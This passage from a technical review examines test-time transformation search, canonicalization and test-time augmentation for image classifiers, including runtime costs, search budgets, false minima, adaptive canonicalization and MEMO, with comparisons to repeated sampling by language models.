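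| Rotation, segmentation | 4 | 10 | 19.1 | 0.94 |
| Contrast | 12 | 0 | 3.97 | 1.22 |
| Colour shift | 35 | 0 | 11.6 | 5.2 |
| Colour correction | 60 | 1 | 46.2 | 10.3 |
| 3D viewpoint | 61 | 5 | – | 13.3 |
| Camera in a 3D scene | 500 | 0 | 49.5 | 238.1 |

Operation counts predict these times poorly. Compared with the search over eight rotations, the segmentation search did seven times as much arithmetic but took only twice as long, while the colour search did four and a half times as much and took eleven times as long. The number of rounds that must run in sequence probably explains much of this. The program can score all the rotations and diffusion steps together, because here each step only predicts the noise in a separately noised copy and does not need the previous step's result. The colour search used Bayesian optimisation, with 15 initial points followed by 20 iterations, and each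 iteration could start only after the previous one finished and then had to refit the statistical model. The time per candidate was 0.06 seconds for the eight rotations and 0.15 seconds for colour, although both used only CLIP for the score.

Singhal and colleagues calculate that, with enough parallel hardware, runtime could fall to that of the slowest single part, whether a classifier pass, a CLIP pass or a diffusion step. This would require classifying all the candidates while they are being scored, before the winner is known. The N classifier passes in their formula, otherwise unnecessary, would then save one round. The calculation cannot apply to Bayesian optimisation, and it leaves out the time needed to make the candidates.

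Creating a candidate by rotating a picture takes almost no time, but rendering one from a new 3D viewpoint takes much longer. The 3D search spent 45% of its 13.3 seconds, about 6 seconds, building a 3D model of the object, which it does once per input regardless of how many views it renders. The other 7.3 seconds average 0.12 seconds for each of the 61 candidates, so cutting the number of candidates to a third would save about 5 seconds, and the search would still take more than 8.

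*(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search* (2026) reports a similar breakdown of runtime for image generators that produce a sequence of tokens and then convert it into pixels. On an H100 GPU, the time to generate N images and keep the best grew in proportion to N, and generating the tokens took most of it. Beam search converted unfinished sequences into pixels at every step to score them, and as the number of steps grew, these conversions took most of the time. Scoring took almost no time with either method. A faster converter would therefore shorten beam search without changing the number of candidates it evaluates.

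The 238.1 seconds for the camera search are harder to interpret because the number of candidates is unclear. The runtime table in the FoCal paper lists 500, but 49.5 trillion operations is exactly what 150 CLIP passes need, and the experiment used 150 iterations of Bayesian optimisation. Each candidate took about 0.5 seconds if there were 500 and 1.6 seconds if there were 150. Both figures are far above the 0.06 seconds for a rotation, and CLIP cannot account for the difference. Most of the extra time must have gone on rendering the scene and running the optimiser, whose exact Gaussian process takes time proportional to the cube of the number of points already tried.

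### The extra time and memory for the score

Scores that reuse the classifier's features don't need the second model, but they add some computation after each forward pass. Lindner and colleagues timed the same 60-evaluation search with each score and compared the runtimes with that of logit energy.

| Score | MNIST | EMNIST | TU Berlin | ModelNet10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit energy (milliseconds per input) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 5.82 | 35.84 |
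| Class averages (relative time) | 1.04 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| Nearest neighbours (relative time) | 1.26 | 1.21 | 1.06 | 1.04 |
| Nearest neighbours per class, mixed distance (relative time) | 1.62 | 1.88 | 1.11 | 1.13 |

Using nearest neighbours increased runtime by about a quarter on MNIST, where the classifier is small and the program must compare every candidate with tens of thousands of stored digits. On slower networks, the comparison adds almost nothing to the total, as on SI-Score. The differences on ModelNet10 are close to the measurement noise, since entropy ran 10% faster than energy there even though the two take practically the same calculation.

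The 88% increase on EMNIST is partly due to the implementation. The code calculates the two kinds of distance separately, and for the per-class distance it measures the distance to every stored example before discarding those from other classes. Lindner and colleagues expect a purpose-built routine to be faster. They also tried a library for approximate nearest-neighbour search, but it gave no speed-up on MNIST. Storing fewer examples would help on larger datasets.

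The memory needed is the number of stored examples times the number of features kept for each times the bytes per feature. For MNIST, 54,000 stored digits with 1,024 features each take 211 megabytes at four bytes per feature (counting a megabyte as 2²⁰ bytes), which is exactly what nearest neighbours added to the classifier's storage. Sixteen-bit numbers would halve it. For the ImageNet test, the program drew its examples from about 86,000 photographs and kept 4,096 features for each. At four bytes per feature, that takes as much as 1.3 gigabytes, more than ten times the size of the ResNet-50 classifier itself. On a card with little memory, this may matter more than the extra time, which was under 5% in that test.

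Dropout multiplies the work by M only if the program repeats the whole network. Lindner and colleagues point out that dropout confined to the final layers adds much less, because the program can run the earlier layers once and reuse their output. If the repeated layers do a fraction p of the network's work, each candidate takes the equivalent of 1 − p + pM full passes. With p = 2% and M = 50, that is 1.98 passes instead of 50, so the tree with 119 candidates takes about 236 passes instead of 5,950. They did not time this form of dropout, but they found that scores using random weights for the last layer alone took 1.39 to 1.71 times as long as plain logit energy, even though their code drew the samples in sequence. However, such samples all share the same early features, so averaging cannot remove an error that arises there.

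The trained scorers instead reduce the computation per candidate, because they are smaller networks. For digits and letters, Lindner and colleagues cut the number of channels in each layer to a quarter, so they could raise the budget from 60 evaluations to 240. Those 240 cover 195 random points, five points refined for four steps each, and the scoring of the five end points. The point-cloud network shrank only about threefold, so they raised its budget to 180.

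Tuning a score also takes computation, but only once. For each score, Lindner and colleagues tried 40 configurations on each of three subsets, each containing a sixth of the validation images, and then 15 more on the full set. With MNIST's 6,000 validation images, that is up to 210,000 searches for each score, or 12.6 million evaluations. At the speed they measured for logit energy, these would take about three minutes. The same number of searches with the point-cloud network would take about two hours, and they had around twenty scores to tune. They describe the computation for tuning as a significant practical challenge.

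## How much accuracy extra search buys

Dropout passes multiply the work of a search, but most of their benefit comes from the first ten. Schmidt and Stober tested this on Fashion-MNIST pictures with affine distortions. Going from one pass to ten raised accuracy by 9.46 points, or about 1.05 points per added pass. Going from ten to 50 raised it by only 1.38 points, or about 0.035 per added pass.

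Averaging the energy over 10 passes removes 68% of its random scatter, and 50 passes remove 86%. Accuracy levels off sooner than the scatter does, because an error in the energy matters only if it changes which candidate is chosen. That rarely happens once the scatter is smaller than the energy gaps between candidates.

The 9.46-point gain probably overstates the value of averaging. A single pass with dropout on is noisier than one with dropout off, so part of the gain only offsets the noise dropout added. A fairer baseline would be a search with dropout off, which also takes one pass per candidate.

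### Wider and deeper trees

Widening the search tree can lower accuracy as well as increase runtime. On MNIST digits with random rotations and scalings, Schmidt and Stober found the largest gains at around three hypotheses and 16 candidates per level. Increasing either number reduced the gains. With these settings, a two-level search evaluates 16 + 48 = 64 candidates.

Keeping more hypotheses may reduce accuracy because the search allows only one per label. A fourth hypothesis must have a different label from the first three, even if every candidate with that label scores badly. At most one hypothesis can have the correct label, so a longer list mostly adds wrong ones. At the next level, the search tries 16 more transformations of each wrong hypothesis, and one of them may score better than the correct hypothesis.

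A finer grid may also weaken the curvature score, which compares the energies of neighbouring candidates. Halving the spacing cuts the difference between these energies to about a quarter, but the dropout noise in each energy stays the same.

The program must both keep the right hypothesis during the search and choose it at the end. On rotated and sheared Fashion-MNIST pictures, Schmidt and Stober found ranges of distortion where the second hypothesis was more accurate on average than the leading one. They tried choosing the hypothesis whose label was most common in the whole tree, but this was only slightly better than using the score.

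Extra depth made no measurable difference to accuracy. Schmidt and Stober compared the three-level search with a five-level one that repeats the rotation and scaling levels at the end so that it can correct early mistakes. The two extra levels nearly double the number of candidates.

| Test pictures | Three levels (%) | Five levels (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST without the 9s | 88.89 | 89.81 | +0.92 |
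| Fashion-MNIST | 38.47 | 37.58 | −0.89 |
| GTSRB | 66.44 | 67.09 | +0.65 |

On MNIST, the standard deviation over the 25 runs was about 14 points, so each average has a standard error of about 2.8 points, and a change of 0.9 points could easily be chance. The estimated transformations did not get closer to the true ones either, as the average distance between their matrices was 18.80 with three levels and 18.98 with five.

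### Total budget and the geometry of random samples

Lindner and colleagues varied the number of evaluations and retuned each search method at every budget. On EMNIST, random search with refinement did well when given more than about 30 evaluations, but methods based on coordinate descent could beat it with fewer. Results on MNIST and ModelNet10 were similar. On the TU Berlin sketches, the coordinate descent methods stayed ahead even at larger budgets, and the tree search did especially well.

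Geometry can explain why random search needs a larger budget. The earlier calculation for 60 random points and five settings extends to any numbers N and D. If the classifier tolerates a fraction r of each setting's range, a random sample gets all D settings right with probability r^D, and N independent samples all miss with probability (1 − r^D)^N. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

1 − (1 − r^D)^N.

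The table uses r = 0.2.

| Settings | Chance of a hit per sample | Samples for a 95% chance | Chance with 60 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 14 | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 4% | 74 | 91% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 373 | 38% |
| 5 | 0.032% | 9,361 | 1.9% |

Coordinate descent avoids this growth by tuning one setting at a time. Five evenly spaced values always include one inside an interval that covers a fifth of the range, so 15 evaluations are enough for three settings and 25 for five. But the right angle must score best even while the size and slant are still wrong. Otherwise, trying more angles does not help, whereas random search scores each correction as a whole and keeps gaining from new samples. This would explain why random search overtakes coordinate descent as the budget grows.

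Real classifiers must tolerate much larger errors than r = 0.2 allows. Refined random search reached 89.8% accuracy on distorted MNIST, starting from 46 random points in five dimensions. If each correct label required a hit among those points, r would have to be about 0.55 to reach that accuracy. This estimate is rough because refinement can turn near misses into hits and the program does not always choose a hit.

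The formula also assumes that all pictures are equally hard. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows how much this matters when language models make repeated attempts at mathematics problems. On average, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a problem in the MATH benchmark on 27% of its attempts. If all problems were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them at least once. The solve rates measured for each problem give only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

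Pictures probably differ in a similar way. A thick, simple digit may be recognisable after many different partial corrections, while a badly drawn one may need an almost exact correction. If so, early evaluations handle most of the easy pictures, and later ones go mainly to pictures where each attempt is very unlikely to succeed.

### Lower scores and worse labels

The program selects the candidate with the lowest score, so a hit improves the result only if it has that score. Because the score is only a proxy for correctness, a more thorough search may find a candidate with a lower score but the wrong label, as with the pizza in front of the lake.

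Lindner and colleagues measured how well each method minimised the score. Their relative distance is

(score found − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score),

where the lowest and highest scores for each picture come from all runs of all methods. A method that always found the lowest known score would have a distance of 0.

With 60 evaluations on EMNIST, evenly spaced weighted coordinate descent had a distance of 0.22 from the minimum and an accuracy of 83.0%. Random search reached 87.0% even though its distance was much larger, at 0.46. (These are probably the MNIST results, because the MNIST and EMNIST headings appear to be swapped.) On the sketches, the same coordinate method had the highest accuracy, 28.7%, even though it also had the largest distance, 0.69.

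Adding refinement to random search cut the distance from 0.46 to 0.27 and raised accuracy by a point, so lower scores are not harmful in themselves. Accuracy seems to depend on where a method finds its low scores as well as how low they are. The figures also average over three different scores, so a method may do well at minimising a score that predicts the label poorly.

The shape of the minima may explain why the less thorough search classifies better. Lindner and colleagues plotted several scores for one EMNIST character under different rotations and shears. The scores were largely consistent about which versions looked unfamiliar, but their minima were in different places. Random points mostly land in broad regions of low scores, while a search that concentrates on one setting at a time may find a narrow minimum. If narrow minima are more often wrong, the more thorough search will make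 more errors. However, Schmidt and Stober's curvature score relies on the opposite pattern, with sharp true minima and broad false ones, so this explanation is unlikely to hold for every score and dataset.

An invented example shows how wrong candidates can win by chance. The correct candidate has a score of −10. The wrong candidates' exact scores average −7, with a standard deviation of 1. Each dropout pass adds a random error with a standard deviation of 2, so the wrong candidates' scores averaged over M passes have a standard deviation of √(1 + 4/M). For simplicity, the correct candidate's score has no error, and the wrong scores are independent and normally distributed. The table gives the chance that the correct candidate still has the lowest score.

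| Wrong candidates | One pass | Ten passes | 50 passes | Unlimited passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22% | 91% | 97% | 98% |
| 60 | 0.4% | 71% | 89% | 92% |
| 500 | 0% | 6% | 38% | 51% |

With 16 wrong candidates, most of the benefit comes from the first ten passes, as in the Fashion-MNIST experiment. With 500, the correct candidate still loses about half the time even with unlimited passes, because a larger set is more likely to contain a wrong candidate that scores very low in every pass.

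The example exaggerates the danger in two ways. Neighbouring transformations produce similar pictures with similar scores, so 500 candidates do not give 500 independent chances of an error. A wider search also usually adds correct candidates, but the example always has only one.

### Theory from repeated sampling

A similar problem arises when a language model writes many answers to one question and a program picks one. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studies models that keep writing solutions to a programming task until one passes a set of unit tests. The tests miss some bugs, so a wrong solution sometimes passes. More attempts raise the chance that some solution passes, but not the chance that a passing solution is correct.

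Iyengar gives the exact formula. Let a be the probability that a candidate is correct and the checker accepts it, and let s be the probability that the checker accepts a candidate at all. If the program picks at random among the accepted candidates, its chance of success after N attempts is

(a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N).

Suppose the checker accepts s = 10% of all candidates, and a = 8% of all candidates are both accepted and correct, while the other 2% are accepted but wrong. The success rate is 52% after ten attempts and 80% after 60, and it can never exceed a/s = 80%.

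If a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, further attempts can make matters worse. Stroebl and colleagues let several models make up to 200 attempts at each task and scored a correct solution as +1, a wrong one that passed as −4, and no passing solution as 0. The best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in their main comparison, even with no penalty for computation. The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, and on the harder tasks that remained, a passing solution was more likely to be wrong.

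This result also applies to a transformation search that stops at the first candidate below a fixed score. Most searches instead take the candidate with the lowest score, and Iyengar derives a different limit for this case. As N grows, the chance of success approaches the share of correct candidates among those with the very lowest scores. This share can be higher or lower than a/s.

In experiments with language models, choosing the answer with the highest combined score from several automatic checkers gave 86% to 93% accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, compared with about 81% for accepting answers on the verdicts of language-model judges. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the same method gave about 43%, worse than the 46% to 49% from a single call to one judge.

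A small calculation shows what can happen with transformations. Suppose that, for some picture, 3% of random candidates are good corrections with low scores, 0.1% are false minima with even lower scores, and the rest are wrong and score badly. The search succeeds if it finds at least one good correction and no false minimum, which has probability

0.999^N − 0.969^N.

If every picture has a false minimum, accuracy is 26% with ten candidates and 79% with 60, and peaks at 86% with about 113. It then drops to 61% with 500 candidates and below 1% with 5,000. If only one picture in ten has a false minimum, average accuracy is 83% with 60 candidates, 98% with 200 and 90% with 5,000.

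The final 90% is the share of pictures whose lowest-scoring version has the correct label. This is the maximum accuracy for any search that minimises the score, and only a better score or different search limits can raise it. Wider limits can also lower it by adding more false minima.

Iyengar's formulas require candidates to be independent once the task is fixed. Independent random transformations of one picture meet this condition, and Sobol points come close. Tree search and gradient refinement do not meet it, because the scores of earlier candidates determine which ones come later. Stroebl and colleagues also assume that the tests never reject a correct solution, which is unrealistic when the test is a threshold on a score. Their penalty for wrong answers applies only if the search can decline to give a label.

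In transformation search, the checker is also less independent of the answer than in code generation. Unit tests do not depend on the model that wrote the program, but logit energy comes from the same network as the label. If a sideways shirt activates the network's features for a bag, the network gives it both the wrong label and a low energy.

Repeated checks can share an error in the same way. Iyengar compared one call to a randomly chosen language-model judge with the majority verdict of nine calls. On MATH-500, the majority accepted 95.5% of correct answers, against 93.1% for a single call, but also 53.4% of wrong ones, against 50.7%. A third of the wrong answers each fooled at least six of the eight available judges, so most majorities accepted them too. The extra calls changed overall success by at most 0.3 points. On GPQA the judges' errors were less consistent, and nine calls added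 1.2 to 4.8 points, depending on the number of answers. Averaging over dropout passes also fails to remove errors that the passes share.

Other work also links the value of more candidates to the quality of the checker. *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) measures how well a scoring model tracks true quality and uses this to predict how the quality of personalised text rises with the number of candidates. The predictions had an average relative error of 2.9% over 15 combinations of task and scoring model. Extra candidates brought almost no improvement when the effective correlation between score and quality was close to zero. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) analyses how the loss depends on the available candidates and the checker's errors.

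For transformation search, this suggests measuring accuracy on labelled pictures at several budgets before choosing a budget. If accuracy stops rising while the scores keep falling, it makes sense to improve the scoring function before adding evaluations.

### Nearby inputs with different canonical forms

Even a perfect search would be unstable when two versions of a picture have almost the same score. Suppose the upright version of a photograph scores −8.00 and a sideways version scores −7.99. If a slight change in lighting swaps the two scores, the lowest score is still −8.00, but the search now gives the classifier a picture turned by 90 degrees. The canonical form is then a discontinuous function of the input, so an arbitrarily small change in the input can make it jump.

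Lindner and colleagues note that such near ties can also make two searches of the same picture give different results if they start from different points. A program could return several canonical forms instead of one, but finding several separate minima takes much more computation.

Lin and Levie (2025), in *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks*, point out that ordinary canonicalization cannot avoid discontinuity in many cases. Their alternative lets each class choose its own version of the input. If f_j(x) is the network's output for class j, the method computes

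F_j(x) = the maximum of f_j(g·x) over all transformations g

for every class, and returns the class with the largest F_j. To decide whether a picture shows a horse, the program looks for the orientation that looks most like a horse. It then does the same for dogs and cats.

These outputs are continuous, although the chosen orientations may jump. Let x' be an input so close to x that f_j(g·x') and f_j(g·x) differ by less than ε for every g.

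- If g₀ gives the maximum for x, then f_j(g₀·x') is greater than F_j(x) − ε, so F_j(x') is also greater than F_j(x) − ε.
- Exchanging x and x' gives F_j(x) greater than F_j(x') − ε, so the two maxima differ by less than ε.

The proof requires that one small change in the input have a small effect under all transformations at once. Lin and Levie show that rotations of 3D point clouds of bounded size meet this condition.

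Suppose one orientation gives outputs of 0.90 for "dog" and 0.05 for "cat", and another gives 0.10 for "dog" and 0.89 for "cat". Ordinary canonicalization by highest confidence picks the first orientation. If a small change to the input lowers the first orientation's "dog" output to 0.89 and raises the second's "cat" output to 0.90, the method picks the second orientation instead, and the final output for "dog" falls from 0.90 to 0.10. Adaptive canonicalization gives 0.90 for "dog" and 0.89 for "cat" before the change, and 0.89 for "dog" and 0.90 for "cat" after it.

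The label still changes from "dog" to "cat" with both methods. If the ordinary search picks the version with the highest output for any class, both methods always return the same label, apart from ties, because the largest output over all versions and classes is the same whether the program compares versions or classes first. For an existing classifier, the main benefit is that the outputs show when two classes are close. The method does not remove false minima, since a wrong class can still have a high output at some orientation.

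Lin and Levie list the need for a separate optimisation for each class as a limitation of their method. In their experiments, they approximate the maximum with random transformations and a few gradient steps. If a single network produces all the class outputs, the classes can share the random transformations, and only the gradient steps need a separate run for each class. For a fixed set of transformations, the continuity proof still holds, but the invariance is only approximate. If the program draws new transformations each time, the outputs vary from run to run.

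The method was tested on ModelNet40, a set of 12,311 3D shapes in 40 categories, with every test shape in a random orientation. The table compares the method with other ways of handling rotation in two point-cloud networks.

| Method | PointNet (%) | DGCNN (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated copies added to the training set | 75.8 | 89.0 |
| Equivariant architecture | 77.2 | 90.2 |
| Ordinary learned canonicalization | 79.7 | 90.0 |
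| Adaptive canonicalization | 81.1 | 91.6 |

The gain over ordinary canonicalization is 1.4 points with PointNet and 1.6 with DGCNN, not much more than the reported variation of about one point. Lin and Levie also used the search during training, so each network learned to work with the orientations selected for each class. The gain may therefore come from this training rather than from continuity, and it does not measure how much accuracy the method would add to an already trained classifier.

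## Averaging over transformed copies instead of choosing one

A program that has run a classifier on 17 rotations of a picture can average the 17 predictions and return the class with the highest average probability. This is called test-time augmentation, and it needs no score for choosing among the rotations. Molchanov, Lyzhov and colleagues (2020), in *Greedy Policy Search*, trace its use in deep learning to 2012, when researchers averaged predictions over random crops and mirror images of each test photograph.

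### What extra copies converge to

Let A be the chosen set of transformations, and let p(y|x) be the probability that the classifier gives to class y for picture x. The mean prediction is

p̄(y|x) = the average of p(y|a(x)) over all a in A.

If the set of transformations A is small, the program can run the classifier on every copy and get the exact mean prediction. If A is large or continuous, the program draws N transformations at random and averages over those, which gives a Monte Carlo estimate of the mean. *MEMO* (Zhang, Levine and Finn, 2021) writes test-time augmentation in this form. If the probability of a class varies between copies with standard deviation σ, the standard error of the estimate is σ/√N. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so σ is at most 0.5, and the standard error is at most 0.125 with 16 copies and 0.0625 with 64.

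Averaging over a whole group of transformations also gives invariance, for the same reason as canonicalization. Turning a picture by 45 degrees only reorders its eight rotated copies, so their average stays the same. Lindner and colleagues point out that averaging over a random sample from a convenient range of angles does not guarantee invariance.

Averaging more copies reduces the sampling error but doesn't change the mean prediction being estimated. That mean may be wrong if most of the transformations in A make the image unlike those the classifier was trained on.

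In this invented example, a photograph of a chair is tilted by 22.5 degrees, and the program makes eight copies, 45 degrees apart. Two copies lean by 22.5 degrees, and the classifier recognises both. The other six lean by at least 67.5 degrees. The table gives the probabilities of "chair" and "ladder" in two versions of the example. The remaining probability is spread thinly over many other classes.

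| Copies | Errors agree: chair | Errors agree: ladder | Errors scatter: chair | Errors scatter: ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two recognisable copies, each | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| One unfamiliar copy | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Five other unfamiliar copies, each | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average of all eight | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.19 |

When the errors agree, averaging returns "ladder", while choosing the most confident copy returns "chair". When the errors scatter, one unfamiliar copy happens to look very much like a ladder. Selection picks this copy and returns "ladder", while averaging returns "chair" because the other copies outweigh it.

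Suppose the program draws its copies at random from the eight, with repeats allowed, and the errors agree. Averaging more copies then makes the result worse. The average gives the right label 26% of the time with four copies, 19% with 16, and 10% with 64.

Molchanov and colleagues found that using more copies helped much more with strong distortions than with mild ones. One of their CIFAR-100 classifiers, trained on strongly distorted pictures, labelled 78.1% of ordinary test pictures correctly. Averaging over the same strong distortions gave 77.2% with five copies, 79.7% with ten and 81.7% with 100. Averaging over mild crops and mirror images gave 80.5% with five copies and 81.3% with 100. Strong distortions probably make the predictions vary more, so the average needs more copies to settle.

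The other case is ImageNet-C, the benchmark of corrupted photographs. Its usual measure is the mean corruption error, which compares a network's errors with those of an older network, so lower is better. A ResNet-50 scored 0.687 on a single central crop. Averaging over random crops and mirror images gave 0.723 with five copies, 0.708 with ten and 0.701 with 20. These three figures fit a curve that falls towards about 0.693, with the remaining gap inversely proportional to the number of copies, so even an unlimited number would probably do slightly worse than the single crop. One likely reason is that the benchmark's photographs are already cropped, and cropping them again removes more of the scene.

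*I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* (2026) reports that averaging over more copies also lowered accuracy on medical images for most combinations of network and dataset. In one exception, a ResNet-18 gained 1.6 points on images of skin lesions. On blood-cell images, a ResNet-18 averaging over 25 copies reached 90.1% accuracy when the copies differed only in intensity, 88.1% when they differed in geometry, and 85.4% when they differed in both. Taking a majority vote or weighting the copies by confidence made little difference compared with the choice of transformations.

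### Comparisons with search

For the vision transformer on SI-Score, averaging over 16 rotations of each picture did about as well as Schmidt and Stober's search (49.5% against 49.0%). Averaging needed 16 passes per picture, while the search would need 850.

With a ResNet-50, averaging over 16 rotations reached 54.9%, compared with 48.3% for choosing one of 17 by logit energy and 60.7% for choosing by per-class nearest neighbours. The methods take almost the same number of passes, so the comparison is at nearly equal computation. Averaging is the safer choice for a user without a reliable score.

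Lindner and colleagues also compared the two approaches on distorted digits, letters, sketches and 3D shapes, and their best search beat averaging on all four. But the search had 60 evaluations per input and averaging had only eight, so some of the advantage may come from the extra evaluations.

On pictures in random orientations, Singhal and colleagues compared averaging with FoCal, which scores candidates using large pretrained models. Both methods used eight rotations, and CLIP was the classifier.

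| Test pictures | CLIP alone (%) | Average of eight rotations (%) | FoCal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 65.4 | 82.8 | 93.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50.6 | 61.7 | 76.2 |
| STL10 | 93.4 | 96.6 | 97.5 |

FoCal beat averaging by 10.9, 14.5 and 0.9 points. The gap is smallest on STL10, where CLIP classifies most pictures correctly at any angle, so the average over the eight copies includes few wrong predictions. On CIFAR-100, CLIP classifies only about half correctly.

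Averaging and FoCal used equal computation in this comparison only because CLIP both scored and classified the pictures. With a much smaller classifier, averaging would take far less computation than FoCal.

The comparison on 3D viewpoints is less even. Singhal and colleagues generated 60 views of each object and averaged the predictions over either random views or the lowest-scoring ones.

| Views averaged | Random views (%) | Lowest-scoring views (%) |
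|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.8 | 79.5 |
| 5 | 75.2 | 84.1 |
| 10 | 76.4 | 84.5 |

The single view chosen by FoCal beat the average of ten random views by 3.1 points. But FoCal had to score all 60 views first, and each score took one CLIP pass and five diffusion steps. That is 360 passes through large models before the first classification, while plain averaging needed only ten classifications.

A fairer test would average over all 60 views. Singhal and colleagues do not list that result, but accuracy with random views levels off quickly. If the gap to its limit keeps shrinking in inverse proportion to the number of views, averaging all 60 would give about 77%, still below the accuracy with one selected view. So the advantage of selection probably comes from the score and not just from the extra computation.

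When the classifier handled the original view worst, averaging over ten random views gave 63.7% accuracy, while choosing the single lowest-scoring view gave 61.6%. Averaging can therefore beat selection on the hardest inputs, perhaps because the generated views are less reliable there and an average depends less on any one of them.

### Averaging only the best copies

Selection and averaging are two extremes of a weighted average,

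Σ w_i · p(y|a_i(x)), with weights w_i that add up to 1.

Plain averaging gives each of the N copies a weight of 1/N, while selection gives one copy all the weight. *Test-Time Augmentation Meets Variational Bayes* (2024) explains that keeping only the best few copies is equivalent to giving the others zero weight.

In the chair example, averaging the three most confident copies gives the right answer in both versions. When the errors agree, "chair" gets 0.63 and "ladder" 0.20. When they scatter, "chair" gets 0.61 and "ladder" 0.35, because two of the three copies are recognisable and only one is misleading. Averaging works as long as the score ranks enough good copies near the top.

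In FoCal's 3D results, averaging the five best (lowest-scoring) views instead of using only the best one raised accuracy by 4.6 points, and averaging ten added another 0.4. The additional views took almost no extra computation because the program had already generated and scored them and only had to classify them.

The weights can also be learned from labelled data. *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation* (2020) describes how plain averaging can turn correct predictions into wrong ones, and proposes learning a fixed weight for each transformation instead. This raised accuracy by up to 2.5 points. The weights are learned before the classifier is put into use, but every copy with a weight above zero still needs its own pass through the classifier.

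### Choosing the transformations before use

Other methods also choose in advance which copies to use, so the program creates only those. Most date from 2020 to 2022, and the sizes of their gains apply to the networks of that time.

Greedy policy search looks for one good set of transformations for all pictures. For ImageNet, Molchanov and colleagues used this procedure:

1. Draw about 800 random chains of transformations, such as a crop followed by a change of contrast.
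2. Run the classifier on labelled validation pictures under every chain, and store the predictions.
3. Start with an empty set and repeatedly add the chain that most improves the averaged prediction.

They measured improvement by the log-probability of the correct class, after correcting for general over- or underconfidence, because accuracy turned out to be too noisy.

Their validation set had about 25,000 photographs, so the second step takes about 20 million passes. The third step takes none because it only combines stored predictions. Each picture then takes one pass per copy, as with random averaging, but needs fewer copies. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, a ResNet-50 reached 79.2% with one crop, 80.3% with ten random copies and 80.4% with five copies from the learned set. On ImageNet-C, ten learned copies lowered the mean corruption error to 0.675, whereas random crops had raised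 it. A set learned on a small network also worked on a much larger one, which reduces the preparation needed.

With a fixed set of transformations, the program applies the same changes to an upside-down photograph as to an upright one. Molchanov and colleagues suggest that sets that depend on the picture might help under distribution shift.

In *Learning Loss for Test-Time Augmentation*, Kim, Kim and Kim (2020) select transformations separately for each picture. They train an extra network module to predict how large the classifier's loss would be after each of 12 transformations, such as a small rotation, a zoom or a blur. They then apply only the transformations with the lowest predicted losses and average the classifier's results. Training the module requires running the classifier on all the transformed copies of the training pictures, but during use a single prediction from the module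 replaces trying all 12. On ordinary ImageNet photographs with five possible crops, using the one crop selected by the module did almost as well as averaging over all five, and averaging two selected crops did better.

They also calculated that a ResNet-50 with 77.6% accuracy would reach 87.6% if a perfect predictor always chose the transformation with the lowest true loss, and would fall to 73.1% if the transformation were chosen at random. But finding the true loss requires the correct label, so the perfect predictor in effect gets 12 attempts at each picture and succeeds if any of them is correct. No real score or predictor can be expected to come close to 87.6%.

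Two methods adapt the transformations to each picture instead of using a fixed list. *Dynamic Test-Time Augmentation via Differentiable Functions* (2022) generates a transformation from a large range of possibilities. *Learning Instance-Specific Augmentations by Capturing Local Invariances* (2022) trains a network to output a range of suitable transformations for each picture, then averages the classifier's logits over random draws from that range. The classifier can stay fixed while this network trains.

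Part of the appeal of search is that it can work without labelled data or training, and all these methods lose that advantage. They also still require extra computation for averaging. *Test-time augmentation improves efficiency in conformal prediction* (2025) applies learned averaging to classifiers that return a set of possible labels, and finds that it makes the sets smaller. The paper lists the need for labelled data and several forward passes as limitations.

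Averaging can also add little when a network has been trained on transformed inputs. *When and How to Canonize* (2026) tested this on molecules, which have several equivalent numerical descriptions. The researchers trained a network on randomly chosen descriptions, then compared a single pass with an average over several descriptions. In nine settings, averaging changed the average precision, a measure of prediction quality between 0 and 1, by between −0.0002 and +0.0005, no more than the variation between training runs. They gave each training method equal computation, but averaging still required more passes during use.

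### Updating the model for each picture

MEMO uses the averaged prediction to change the classifier, which makes it a form of test-time adaptation. It processes each picture in four steps:

1. Make N randomly transformed copies and average the classifier's predictions, as in test-time augmentation.
2. Compute the entropy of the average, −Σ p̄(y|x) · log p̄(y|x), which is low when the average strongly favours one class.
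3. Change all the network's parameters by one gradient step that lowers this entropy.
4. Classify the original picture with the changed network, then restore the old parameters.

Lowering the entropy of the average prediction makes the predictions for the copies agree and makes each one confident. For example, if the network assigns all its probability to "dog" for one copy and to "cat" for another, each prediction has an entropy of zero, but their average is half dog and half cat, with an entropy of 0.69. That entropy can fall only if the predictions shift toward the same class.

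The network's predictions may still come to agree on the wrong class. In the chair example where the errors agree, the average gives "ladder" the highest probability, so a step towards more confidence will tend to strengthen that error. Restoring the parameters keeps such errors from accumulating. In preliminary tests without restoring them, the network tended to end up giving every picture the same label with full confidence.

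Zhang and colleagues tested MEMO on several kinds of distribution shift, but not on arbitrary rotations. ImageNet-R contains artistic renderings of ImageNet classes, ImageNet-A contains photographs selected because classifiers get them wrong, and CIFAR-10-C is a corrupted version of CIFAR-10. The table gives error rates, so lower is better.

| Network and test set | Alone (%) | Averaging (%) | MEMO (%) |
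|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-26, CIFAR-10-C | 22.5 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-R | 63.9 | 61.3 | 58.8 |
| Robust vision transformer, ImageNet-R | 52.3 | 49.0 | 43.8 |
| Robust vision transformer, ImageNet-A | 73.9 | 68.9 | 69.8 |
| ResNeXt-101 pretrained on Instagram pictures, ImageNet-A | 54.9 | 49.1 | 43.2 |

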